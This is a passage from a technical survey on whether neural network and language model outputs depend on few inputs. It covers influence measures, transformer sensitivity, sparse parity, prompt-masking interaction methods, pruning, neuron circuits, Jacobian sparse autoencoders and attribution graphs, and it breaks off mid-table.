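Keller, Mossel and Sen (2009), in *Geometric influences*, define influence for continuous inputs by the size of the boundary between "yes" and "no" outputs. An input's geometric influence is the probability density at the points where varying that input switches the output, averaged over random values of the other inputs. For a smooth graded function, the equivalent is the average absolute slope in that input, $\mathbb{E}\,|\partial_i f|$, so geometric influence is the continuous version of absolute influence. Keller and colleagues proved a junta theorem for monotone sets, where raising an input always pushes the output in the same direction, and Bouyrie extended it to real-valued functions. Haris and colleagues apply the measure to the tokens that language models read.

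Geometric influence depends on the choice of axes. Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal variables. A unit that outputs "yes" when $x_1 > 0$ has a total geometric influence of 0.4, while a unit that outputs "yes" when the sum of 10,000 inputs is positive has a total of 40. But rotating the input space turns one unit into the other without changing the distribution of the inputs. Keller and colleagues show that randomly rotating any convex set that meets a mild regularity condition gives an average total of at least order $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs.

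With normally distributed inputs, the normalised sum depends on only one variable, the component of the input along the direction $(1, \dots, 1)/\sqrt n$. Anindya De, Elchanan Mossel and Joe Neeman call a function a linear $k$-junta if $k$ directions determine its output. They showed in 2019 that no fixed number of queries is enough to test whether an arbitrary two-valued function is close to a linear $k$-junta. But if the boundary between the function's two values has limited surface area, the number of queries needed depends on $k$, the area and the permitted error, and not on $n$.

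The number of directions is not very informative for a single neuron. Every standard neuron applies one function to one weighted sum, so it is a linear 1-junta in its direct inputs whatever its weights are. The number becomes informative for an output several layers later, which can depend on many directions. Even for a single neuron, explaining its direction requires interpreting up to $n$ weights, unless the direction corresponds to a recognisable feature.

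To find the directions, one can average the outer product of the gradient with itself:

$$M = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^\top\right].$$

The diagonal entries of $M$ are the mean squared slopes in each input, and the eigenvalues are those along a set of perpendicular directions that do not depend on the original axes. For the normalised sum, every diagonal entry is $1/n$, but one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are zero. A unit that copies $x_1$ has the same eigenvalues, but its diagonal has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If the inputs are independent standard normal variables, a function of the input's components along the directions with the largest eigenvalues can approximate $f$ with a mean squared error no larger than the sum of the remaining eigenvalues.

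Some functions do not simplify in this way. The normalised sum of squares, $\sum_i (x_i^2 - 1)/\sqrt{2n}$, has $n$ equal eigenvalues, so any $k$ directions explain exactly $k/n$ of its variance, and no rotation reduces the number of inputs it depends on.

Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported in 2024 that in several kinds of trained networks, $W^\top W$, where $W$ is a layer's weight matrix, correlates strongly with the matrix $M$ for that layer's inputs. So training appears to align weights with the directions that affect the output most. This doesn't show that there are few such directions, because the correlation could be equally strong whether $M$ had ten large eigenvalues or a thousand.

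Noise stability can also be defined for normal inputs. Haris and colleagues draw a random input $X$, mix it with independent noise $Z$ to get $Y = \rho X + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$, and average the product $f(X)f(Y)$. They propose this as a measure of a model's simplicity, partly because average sensitivity extends poorly to real values. If the stability is at least $1-\delta$ times the mean square of $f$, components of degree $T$ or higher make up at most a fraction $\delta/(1-\rho^T)$ of that mean square. But rotating the inputs does not change the stability, so the normalised sum of all inputs and a function that returns just one input both have a stability of exactly $\rho$. High stability is therefore evidence that a function is smooth, but whether it depends on few inputs has to be measured separately.

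### Which properties of real networks help

Haris and colleagues calculate the noise stability of a ReLU whose input is a standard normal variable:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{ReLU}(X)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Y)\right] = \frac{1}{2\pi}\left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi - \arccos\rho)\right).$$

The same formula gives the number of inputs needed to predict a ReLU neuron with zero bias. If we keep the inputs that hold a share $\rho$ of the total squared weight and redraw the others, the new weighted sum has correlation $\rho$ with the old one. The covariance between the old and new outputs equals the variance that the kept inputs explain. At $\rho = 0.9$, they explain about 87% of the output's variance.

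The table applies different functions to the normalised sum of 10,000 inputs, with every output rescaled to variance 1. The values are normal approximations.

| Output | Total squared influence | Total absolute influence | Variance explained by 1,000 inputs | Inputs needed to explain 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum itself | 1 | 100 | 10% | 9,000 |
| Clipped at ±1 | 1.3 | 95 | 9% | about 9,200 |
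| ReLU | 1.5 | 86 | 8% | about 9,300 |
| Sign | 80 | 80 | 6% | about 9,900 |

All four units depend on nearly all their inputs. Total absolute influence is high for all of them, but total squared influence is high only for the sign unit. A low squared influence is therefore weak evidence that a ReLU neuron depends on few inputs. The same applies to GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that many language models use, because it also outputs graded values.

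Saturating functions, such as a steep sigmoid, bring the output closer to two values, so Friedgut's theorem becomes approximately valid again. But saturation does not reduce the number of inputs the unit depends on. If we clip the normalised sum at a tenth of a standard deviation and rescale it to run from $-1$ to 1, the total squared influence rises to about 8, and it gets closer to that of majority as the function gets steeper. A unit with many similar weights therefore no longer meets the theorem's condition of low total influence.

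Limited precision has a similar effect. If the output is rounded to multiples of 0.1, most single flips leave it unchanged, but about one in five changes it by 0.1 instead of 0.02. The average absolute change stays the same, while the total squared influence of the normalised sum rises from 1 to about 5. Real networks usually use finer precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 1 differ by 1/128. A single flip in a normalised sum changes the output by more than that if the sum has fewer than 65,536 inputs.

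Finite precision limits Hatami's counterexample, since an input with $r$ levels can select only $r$ others. For 8-bit inputs with equally likely levels, the exponential in O'Donnell's version of Friedgut's theorem has base 256, so the limit is finite but too large to be a useful estimate.

A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately fixes the axes. For example, rotating the outputs of a ReLU layer generally makes some of them negative, and a ReLU layer can't produce negative outputs. It is therefore meaningful to count the earlier neurons that a unit depends on, but not the coordinates of the residual stream. However, fixed axes are no reason to expect the number of neurons to be small.

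Sparse activations help more, though mainly with local dependence, as in the earlier examples with cities. If a unit adds up 10,000 features and only about ten are on at a time, its output is usually just the sum of about ten contributions and a constant.

A unit with very unequal weights depends on few inputs, even if its output is graded. When each weight is 0.9 times the one before, 13 inputs explain 90% of the variance of a ReLU neuron's output. With 10,000 normally distributed weights, it takes about 4,900 inputs.

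The criterion of 90% may also be too lenient for a neuron inside a larger network. Suppose that 100 neurons each have a variance of 1, with 90% of it from a few inputs of their own and 10% from many small inputs whose combined contribution is identical in all 100. If the neurons pass their sums on unchanged and a later unit adds them, their own inputs contribute a variance of $100 \times 0.9 = 90$ and the shared inputs contribute $100^2 \times 0.1 = 1{,}000$. The shared inputs then account for 92% of the later unit's variance, up from 10% in each neuron. If their contributions were independent across neurons, their share would stay at 10%.

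Thresholds reduce this build-up only if the main inputs keep each neuron's sum well away from zero. If the neurons output the signs of their sums and their own contributions are normally distributed, the small shared inputs still account for about 87% of the later unit's variance, because many sums are close enough to zero for those inputs to change their sign. If each neuron's own contribution is instead always above or below zero by three times the standard deviation of the shared part, the shared inputs change a neuron's sign in only about 0.1% of cases, and they account for about 21% of the later unit's variance.

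## How many tokens a trained model's output depends on

When the unit is a language model's output score, its network inputs are the tokens of the prompt. Nobody can test every possible prompt, so some researchers instead feed models strings of bits, to which the definition of total influence applies exactly. Others measure how strongly an output responds to each token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token), or mask parts of a prompt at random and fit a formula to the results.

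### Transformers and recurrent networks

In 2022, Bhattamishra and colleagues compared small transformers with LSTMs on strings of bits. LSTMs are recurrent networks that read one token at a time and carry a running state forward. The researchers measured the probability that flipping one random bit changes the output, which equals total influence divided by the number of bits. For a Boolean function chosen at random, this probability is close to 0.5.

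The two architectures differed even before training. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers were much more likely than LSTMs to have very low sensitivity. With commonly used starting weights, both had low sensitivity, though the transformers' was somewhat lower. The researchers also trained both on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels until the networks fitted every label. Because the labels had no pattern, fitting them did not determine how a network would label other strings. Sensitivity rose in both during training but ended much lower in the transformers.

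A function with low sensitivity can still depend on many inputs. With 40 input bits, the majority of all 40 has a sensitivity of about 0.13 on this scale, close to the 0.1 for the parity of only four of them. The difference between architectures was also not consistent on text, as Bhattamishra and colleagues did not find that transformers consistently converged to less sensitive functions on two collections of film reviews.

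### Why high sensitivity is fragile

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the preference to the architecture. Attention averages over tokens, so one bit among $n$ normally changes the result at another position by only about $1/n$. If every flip is to reverse the output, something must magnify these small changes. Layer normalisation can do so, because it divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries, which may be tiny. If $B$ bounds the combined magnification over all layers, and $I$ is the total influence, then

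$$C\cdot\mathbb{E}[B^2] \;\ge\; \frac{I}{\sqrt{n\log n}} - \frac{H}{n},$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads per layer and $C$ grows with the size of the weights. For parity, $I = n$, so either the weights or the magnification must keep growing as the input gets longer.

Strong magnification also makes the output fragile to small changes in the weights. Hahn and Rofin prove a lower bound on how much the output changes when all the weights of a transformer with outputs of $\pm1$ are given a tiny random change. For long inputs, the mean squared change in the output is at least about $I/n$, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the model's width. For parity this is about 1, which is the error of a model that always outputs zero. A tiny random weight change therefore stops a transformer from computing parity on long inputs, so training is unlikely to find one that does. For majority,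 $I/n$ approaches zero, so the theorem imposes no such restriction.

This explains a bias in transformers against functions in which nearly every token is decisive, but not a bias toward functions that depend on few tokens. The average of $n$ bits has a total influence of $1/n$, while a copy of the first bit has a total influence of 1, so by this measure averaging all the bits is simpler than copying one.

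Applying theorems about very long inputs to ordinary prompts is risky. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for sufficiently long inputs, a randomly initialised transformer has some input at which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. The function that outputs the first bit has no such input, so in theory transformers should be effectively unable to learn it. In the paper's experiments, however, they learn it at practical input lengths.

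Bhavya Vasudeva and colleagues extended sensitivity measurements beyond Boolean inputs. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), they found that lower sensitivity goes with better robustness and with flatter minima, where small changes to the weights barely increase the loss. This finding agrees with Hahn and Rofin's account but does not give the number of tokens a model's output depends on.

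### Sparse parity

In the sparse parity task, the label is the parity of $k$ out of $n$ bits. The output of a model that always computes the label correctly depends on exactly $k$ bits, since flipping any one of them changes the label.

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained networks on 30,000 examples with $n = 40$ and $k = 4$. Transformers generalised well to new strings, while LSTMs fitted every training example but did little better than chance on new ones. When the task was the parity of all 40 bits, the LSTMs generalised and the transformers struggled. When 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong, the transformers still reached perfect accuracy on correctly labelled test strings and did not fit the wrong labels.

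The approximate count in these transformers is therefore four. The exact count could be 40, since a test on 10,000 strings would probably miss a rare exception. The output score that the model turns into a label probably depends slightly on every bit.

There are 91,390 ways to choose four bits out of 40, and with correct labels, 24 random examples are enough to rule out all the wrong choices more than 99% of the time. But the transformers needed more than 1,000 examples and succeeded with 2,500. The difficulty is in searching for the right bits, which becomes much harder as $n$ and $k$ grow. With $n = 100$ and $k = 5$ there are about 75 million choices, and Bhattamishra and colleagues could not get good generalisation.

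Boaz Barak and colleagues studied this search in 2022. They showed that gradient descent finds the relevant bits through steady progress rather than by chance, even though the error in their experiments stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly. The gradient is slightly larger for relevant bits from the start, and training amplifies the difference long before the error falls.

The size of this difference is easy to calculate for a single ReLU neuron with 41 inputs, all weights equal to 1 and no constant. If training rewards the neuron for agreeing with the parity of a set $S$ of four bits, the average gradient for the weight of input $i$ is

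$$g_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\,x_i \prod_{j\in S} x_j \cdot \mathbf{1}\{x_1+\dots+x_{41}>0\}\right].$$

For a relevant bit, $x_i$ cancels one factor of the product, and $g_i$ is half of majority's Fourier coefficient for three bits. For an irrelevant bit, $x_i$ adds a factor, and $g_i$ is half of the coefficient for five bits. The magnitudes are about 0.0016 and 0.00013, so the gradient is 12 times larger for the relevant weights.

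If the weights were proportional to these gradients, the four relevant bits would hold 94% of the neuron's squared weight. The neuron would then depend mainly on four bits, but its exact count would still be 41. It could not compute the label alone, because parity requires that raising an input increase the output in some cases and decrease it in others, and a single input to a standard neuron cannot do both. The network has to combine several neurons that depend mainly on the same four bits.

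Bhattamishra and colleagues expect transformers to use a similar mechanism but say the details are unclear. The calculation above does not explain the transformers' success with 2,500 examples, because the sampling error in each gradient is then about 0.014, nearly nine times the signal in a relevant weight.

The number of relevant inputs alone does not determine how hard a function is to learn. Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro, in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, compare two functions of the same four inputs, hidden among $n$:

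$$y_1 = z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4,$$
$$y_2 = z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_4 + z_1z_3z_4 + z_2z_3z_4.$$

A query here estimates an average over the data, such as a gradient, to a fixed precision. If training minimises squared error, learning $y_1$ takes on the order of $n$ queries, because $z_1$ can be found alone and the others then one at a time. Learning $y_2$ takes on the order of $n^3$, because no correlation with the output appears until three inputs are considered together. If training minimises absolute error, both take about $n$ queries.

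A trained model can also depend on fewer inputs than the task does. Suppose the label depends on eight bits. It equals $x_1$ unless the other seven bits are all "yes", in which case it is the opposite of $x_1$. Suppose also that each bit the model receives has a 10% chance of being wrong. Even when it receives seven "yes" bits, the probability that all seven really are "yes" is only 48%, so the best prediction always copies $x_1$ and ignores the other seven bits. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that transformers trained on noisy inputs converge towards such simpler predictors instead of the true function. LSTMs also fail to learn the true function, but they fail because they overfit the training data.

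### The influence of each token

Haris and colleagues estimated the geometric influence (the average absolute slope) of each token in 256-token sequences for three models trained on ordinary text: GPT-2, Gemma-2B and RoBERTa. They took gradients with respect to the input embeddings, and drew the tokens both uniformly at random and from the distribution the model had learned. They do not specify which output they differentiated or how many sequences they averaged over.

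They report that five to ten tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence. The first and last tokens consistently had the most influence, and every token had some. They call this pattern "junta-like".

The upper end of that range would be unremarkable for any function, since at most ten inputs can each have a tenth of the total influence. It also conflicts with their other finding, that every token has some influence. Ten tokens with a tenth each would leave none for the remaining 246, so if that finding holds, at most nine can reach a tenth.

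The lower end is more informative. If influence were spread evenly, each token would have 0.4% of it, whereas five tokens with a tenth each have half of the total. How much of the output's variance those five explain depends on how the tokens vary together. Suppose the output is a weighted sum, all the tokens vary by the same amount, and the other 251 share the remaining influence equally. The five then explain 98% of the variance if all the tokens vary independently, but only 17% if the contributions of the other 251 always rise and fall together.

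Haris and colleagues compare their count with a limit of 1,024 tokens, which they derive from Friedgut's theorem by taking $2^{I/\varepsilon}$ with $I/\varepsilon = 10$ and ignoring the hidden constant. Since the sequences have only 256 tokens, every function satisfies this limit, and finding fewer than ten influential tokens is not evidence of unusual simplicity. The theorem also limits the size of an approximating junta, not the number of inputs above a given share of influence.

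The importance of the first token may have little to do with its content. Haris and colleagues connect it with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content. Changing the embedding of such a token could disrupt attention throughout the model, which would give the token a high influence. But in many models the first token is the same marker in every text, so it cannot help explain why the output differs between texts. A better test would replace the first token with other tokens that occur in that position.

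The last token has a structural advantage in GPT-2 and Gemma because these models predict the next token from the residual stream at the last position, which the last token's embedding enters directly. This explanation does not apply to RoBERTa, which reads text in both directions and predicts masked tokens.

Averages over many texts can also hide local dependence. For example, the output might always depend on the last token and on four others whose positions vary from text to text. Each middle position would then have a small average influence, even though a few middle tokens matter greatly in every text. Slopes may also miss dependence, because they describe tiny changes to an embedding, while a real edit replaces one token with another. No token had exactly zero influence, so the exact count is 256, but one would expect this from a smooth function with ordinary weights.

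Haris and colleagues also use noise stability to bound the output's Fourier weight on terms of degree 15 or higher. The bounds are at most about 2% of the total weight for all three models and for BERT. This suggests that the outputs are mostly of low degree, but low degree does not limit how many tokens an output depends on.

### Random masks on a single prompt

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) counts interactions within one prompt at a time. The method replaces a chosen subset of the words with a placeholder, records the model's output, and repeats this with thousands of other subsets. If each word that stays is coded as $+1$ and each masked word as $-1$, the output is a function of $n$ bits and has the same kind of Fourier expansion as in Friedgut's proof. The method searches for the largest coefficients without trying every set of words.

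For example, in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score each word separately give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". The expansion can instead include a term for the pair.

Kang and colleagues tested the fitted expansions on 10,000 new random masks per prompt. The table gives averages for three tasks: judging film reviews, answering questions about a passage (DROP), and answering questions that require several articles (HotpotQA). The last column shows results for the better of two methods that give each part its own weight and ignore interactions.

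| Task | Parts of the prompt | Coefficients kept | Variance explained | Without interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 370 | 100% | 84% |
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 118 | 87% | 66% |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 71% | 59% |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 77 | 58% | 29% |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 36 | 55% | 48% |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 108 | 87% | 38% |
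| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 73 | 63% | 53% |

The fit for very short reviews is perfect, but it uses 37% of all possible coefficients on average, so it is not evidence of simplicity. For the longest reviews, 82 coefficients out of more than $2^{1000}$ explain 71% of the variance, which is much stronger evidence. But longer prompts do not necessarily need fewer coefficients. Accuracy falls along with the number of coefficients kept, so the method may be missing many small terms.

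Kang and colleagues used DistilBERT for the film reviews, but it normally accepts at most 512 tokens. Unless they divided the longest reviews into pieces, more than half of the words in those reviews could not have affected the output.

These numbers also count interactions, not words. SPEX's settings limit an interaction to roughly five words, so 82 interactions involve at most about 410 words. The number is closer to 80 if most of the interactions are single words. For one HotpotQA prompt with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

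Random masking keeps or removes each word independently with equal probability, which matches the inputs that Friedgut's theorem assumes, but the theorem also assumes a Boolean output and the model's output is a real number. Because each mask removes about half of the words, the fit describes prompts with many missing words better than prompts with small edits. Each expansion is also specific to one prompt, so these counts measure only how many tokens the output depends on near that prompt.

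In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of model runs about tenfold. They fitted boosted decision trees, a sequence of small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, and then calculated the trees' Fourier coefficients. For film reviews of 256 to 512 words and for images with captions, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full fit.

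Their method relies on a pattern they found in 20 examples from these tasks. When a set of words had one of the largest coefficients, on average more than 80% of the sets obtained by leaving out one word did too. The function $y_1$ above has a similar structure, with each larger term built on a smaller one. The function $y_2$ does not, and Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that boosted trees do worse on functions whose large terms stand alone.

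The models in these experiments were small by current standards. For the question-answering tasks, Butler and colleagues name Llama models with eight billion parameters in their main text and one with three billion in their appendix. Kang and colleagues used the three-billion version. They also tried GPT-4o mini, but only on one puzzle, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people. The model answered wrongly 92% of the time, and SPEX found a negative interaction between both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest the model may have overfitted to the original problem.

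The same methods are hard to apply to long contexts because they require so many model runs. Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks for a prompt with $n$ parts. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, even the lower figure would require about 3.3 million runs. Dividing the prompt into 100 sections and masking whole sections would reduce this to about 1,300 runs, but the result would count sections, not tokens, and a section might matter because of a single word.

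## How many neurons or features an internal unit depends on

A neuron or feature in the middle of a network takes direct inputs from earlier neurons, features and attention heads. When researchers measure how few of these matter, they usually report either circuit size, which is the number of units a model needs for one task, or the local input count, which is the number of connections into one unit that matter on one prompt. They rarely measure the global input count, which is the number of direct inputs that matter to a unit on at least some prompts, even though a complete description of the unit has to cover all of those inputs.

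A unit in a small circuit can still have many inputs. Suppose a neuron adds up 5,000 features, and 4,990 of them have the same value in every sentence of some task. Freezing those 4,990 at their average values doesn't change the neuron's output on that task, so the circuit needs only the other ten. On another task, a different ten may vary. A unit's local count, the number of inputs it uses at a time, can also be much lower than the total number it depends on. The address function, for example, uses only 11 of its 1,034 inputs at a time, though it depends on all of them.

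### Removing weights

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. These weights stay at zero for every prompt, so pruning tests global dependence, at least approximately. Researchers usually measure the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower for better models. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) compares several pruning methods on OPT-125M, a small language model with a perplexity of 27.6 on Wikipedia text before pruning.

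| Method | 50% removed | 70% removed | 80% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude (remove the smallest weights) | 200 | 3,855 | 4,882 | 6,513 |
| Wanda (also considers the size of each input) | 39 | 344 | 1,873 | 4,333 |
| SparseGPT (adjusts the remaining weights) | 37 | 234 | 2,090 | 6,987 |
| ETAPS (prunes gradually and adapts the model) | 31 | 43 | 59 | 80 |

The share of weights that a model can lose therefore depends heavily on the method. Simple methods can remove half, with some loss of performance. At 70%, *UniPruning* (2025) also finds that magnitude pruning and Wanda collapse on larger models, while its own method keeps perplexity within a reasonable range. *ROSE* (2026) improves on SparseGPT at most sparsity levels by processing the weights in a different order. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) improves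 perplexity at 50% sparsity with a light correction after pruning and no retraining, so some of the damage does not come from lost connections.

These percentages leave each neuron with many inputs. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 inputs from the residual stream, so it would keep on average about 2,050 of them at 50% sparsity, 1,230 at 70% and 410 at 90%, though some neurons may lose far more than others. The 2:4 pattern is stricter because it removes two of every four consecutive weights. If the groups of four run along a neuron's inputs, every neuron loses exactly half. With this pattern, UniPruning reduces the average accuracy of LLaMA2-13B on six multiple-choice tests from 58% to 51%. Guessing would score about 31%.

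If a network still works after losing half its weights, that is weak evidence of sparsity, because the same could happen in a network whose neurons all had thousands of useful inputs. If a neuron's weights are normally distributed around zero, the smaller half of them holds only 7% of the total squared weight. With independent inputs of equal variance, removing that half reduces the variance of the neuron's sum by 7%. The smallest 70% of the weights hold 22% of the squared weight, and the smallest 90% hold 56%.

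Pruning also counts coordinates, while the more meaningful inputs are the earlier neurons that write to them. In OPT-125M, the residual stream has 768 coordinates. At 90% sparsity, an earlier neuron writes to about 77 of them and a later neuron reads about 77. If the remaining weights are in random positions, the two sets overlap in all but about one pair of neurons in 5,000. Nearly every earlier neuron therefore still has a non-zero virtual weight to the later one, even though nine tenths of the weights are gone. (A further difficulty is that pruning followed by retraining produces a different network, whose neurons may use their inputs differently.)

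### Circuits of neurons

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or about 459,000 in all. Arora and colleagues asked how many of them the model needs to make a verb agree with its subject. Their test uses unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", each paired with a version that switches the subject between singular and plural. They measure $m$, the model's output score for the correct verb form minus its score for the incorrect one.

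To test a circuit $C$, they replace every neuron outside it with its average activation over a dataset. Faithfulness compares the result with the full model $M$ and with a model in which all neurons are at their averages, written $\varnothing$:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit ablated and everything else intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Arora and colleagues chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four templates and tested the circuits on 40 other pairs.

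The same computation can look much more or less sparse depending on which quantities one calls neurons. Earlier studies often used MLP outputs, the 4,096 numbers that a layer adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used MLP activations, the 14,336 numbers that come out of the nonlinearity, and got similar scores with circuits about 100 times smaller. Each output is a weighted sum of all 14,336 activations, so a signal in one neuron spreads across thousands of outputs.

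The method of ranking neurons matters too. Integrated gradients, the usual method, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value in the paired sentence to its value in the original, and averages the effect on the score. Arora and colleagues obtained smaller circuits with a method called RelP, which needs only one backward pass. RelP treats the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinearity as constants, so that most of the model becomes linear. A neuron $v$ then receives the score

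$$\left(v(x) - v(x')\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $x$ is the original sentence and $x'$ its pair. Neurons in Llama multiply two weighted sums, and a plain gradient would count the product twice, so RelP halves the gradient there.

With this ranking, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. This total counts the same neuron separately at each token position, so there may be even fewer distinct neurons. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller, and results on two Gemma 2 models were similar.

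These 200 neurons depend on the rest of the model to produce the verb. Only MLP neurons can be removed, so the attention layers still run in full. The averages also preserve what the test sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The circuit therefore contains the neurons that distinguish singular from plural, which is a much narrower task than completing the sentence.

Arora and colleagues also counted the connections between neurons, which gives a rough local input count. They started with the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections in each example, and removed the weakest connections. Keeping about 100,000 gave a faithfulness of over 80%. They call this 10% of the candidates, although by their own figures it would be 20%. If all 1,000 neurons remain, they have an average of 100 inputs each, or 50 if the 10% figure is right. Both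 averages are undercounts because the other 458,000 neurons were never candidates.

In another experiment, they asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their threshold selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. Changing the activity of one "say a capital" neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 similar questions. This effect on the output doesn't show how many inputs switch the neuron on. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand because they were active in every dataset and at many positions. This makes the circuit easier to read, but such neurons may be inputs to many others.

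### Derivatives between learned features

Ordinary sparse autoencoders are trained so that few features are active at once, but not so that each feature depends on few earlier ones. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) added this second goal in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained one autoencoder on the inputs of an MLP layer and another on its outputs. Each autoencoder keeps only the $k = 32$ largest feature activations for any token and sets the rest to zero.

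The two autoencoders turn the layer into a function from input features to output features. Starting with the input features $s_x$, the first autoencoder's decoder reconstructs the layer's input, the MLP processes it, and the second autoencoder's encoder converts the result into output features $s_y$. The derivative $\partial s_{y,i}/\partial s_{x,j}$ then measures how strongly a small change in input feature $j$ affects output feature $i$. The table of all these derivatives is the Jacobian of the function. During training, Farnik and colleagues add the penalty

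$$\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}}\right|$$

to the usual reconstruction errors, where $\lambda$ controls its strength.

With 32,000 features on each side, a full table would have about a billion entries per token. But only 32 features are active on each side, so at most $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ entries can be non-zero, and three matrix multiplications can calculate them. Training the pair takes about twice as long as training one standard autoencoder.

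The same shortcut limits the local input count to 32 by construction. Farnik and colleagues place a step before the decoder that passes on only the 32 largest activations. This makes the derivative zero for any input feature that is off, though some of those derivatives would be non-zero without the step. The experiment therefore measures only how many of the 32 active inputs matter, and leaves out any feature that is off but would change the output if it switched on.

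They tested three small models from the Pythia family, with up to 410 million parameters. None of the 1,024 derivatives is exactly zero, so they counted the share above small thresholds such as 0.01. The penalty sharply reduced the share of large derivatives compared with standard autoencoders. For the 410-million model, $\lambda = 0.5$ did this while reducing reconstruction quality only slightly, and the features remained about as interpretable.

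A penalty on absolute values could reduce the number of derivatives above a fixed threshold by shrinking all of them, without concentrating them. Farnik and colleagues therefore compared different norms of the whole table. Norms that weight all entries more evenly fell, while those dominated by the largest entries stayed about the same. The derivatives became a little smaller overall, but most of the change was that fewer of them were large.

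Derivatives describe the effect of small changes, which may differ from the effect of larger ones. To test this, the researchers subtracted 1 from individual input activations, whose median was 2.5. In 97.7% of cases, the output changed by almost exactly the amount the derivative predicted. Most of the exceptions were output features close to switching off, where the derivative was near zero but the subtraction switched the feature off.

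How much an input contributes on a given prompt depends on its activation as well as the derivative, so even an accurate derivative is not enough to measure it. One pair of features in the 410-million model responds to words such as "didn" just before the ending "'t". The derivative between them is about 0.4 and the input's activation is about 20, so the input contributes roughly 8, enough to explain the output's activation of 6 to 7. In an example from another pair, the derivative is 0.33 but the input's activation is at most 0.57, so it contributes no more than 0.19 to an output of 4.7. Many small derivatives can also add up. A threshold of 0.01 would miss 31 inputs that each had a derivative just below 0.01 and an activation of 2.5, although together they could contribute almost 0.8.

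### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Samuel Marks and colleagues, who designed the agreement test above, built circuits from sparse autoencoder features across a whole model. An autoencoder never reconstructs the activations perfectly, so their circuits can include error terms, which are the differences between the true activations and the reconstructions. Arora and colleagues also allowed error terms when they compared features with neurons. Each error term counts as one node but can contain information from any number of neurons, so a circuit of 200 features and error terms may be less sparse than it looks.

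A transcoder is a wider replacement for an MLP layer, trained to reproduce the layer's output from its input with few features active at a time. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer version on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature in this version reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and every later MLP.

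| Model | Features | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

When the features replace the MLPs throughout the 18-layer model, its most likely next token stays the same on about half of the test prompts. The test prompts were ones that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

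An attribution graph shows how features produce one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and normalisation at their values for that prompt and add back the reconstruction errors as separate nodes. Before the threshold that switches a feature on, its value is then a sum of earlier features' activations, each multiplied by a fixed weight. The graph reproduces the model's output exactly, but because it holds the attention patterns fixed, a feature's inputs leave out anything that affects it only by changing where the model attends.

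Before pruning, a feature can have thousands of local inputs. With 235 active features per token, a ten-token prompt has about 2,350 active features, and one near the top of the model at the last token can receive a contribution from nearly all the others. Edges run only from earlier layers to later ones and never from a later token to an earlier one, so the graph could have up to about 1.5 million edges between features. This roughly matches Ameisen and colleagues' remark that even short prompts can have millions of edges.

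They prune the graph by keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. If it has 300 nodes and 30,000 edges, the average node has 100 inputs, similar to the average in Arora and colleagues' circuits. A loop-free graph of 300 nodes can have at most 44,850 edges, so about two thirds of the possible edges would be present. The pruned graph would be small because it has few features, but the average feature would still depend on many others.

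Its size also depends on the cutoff. Ameisen and colleagues pruned at four levels the graph for one prompt about an acronym. Their completeness score is the share of the inputs to influential nodes that the remaining features explain. It differs from Arora and colleagues' measure of the same name.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
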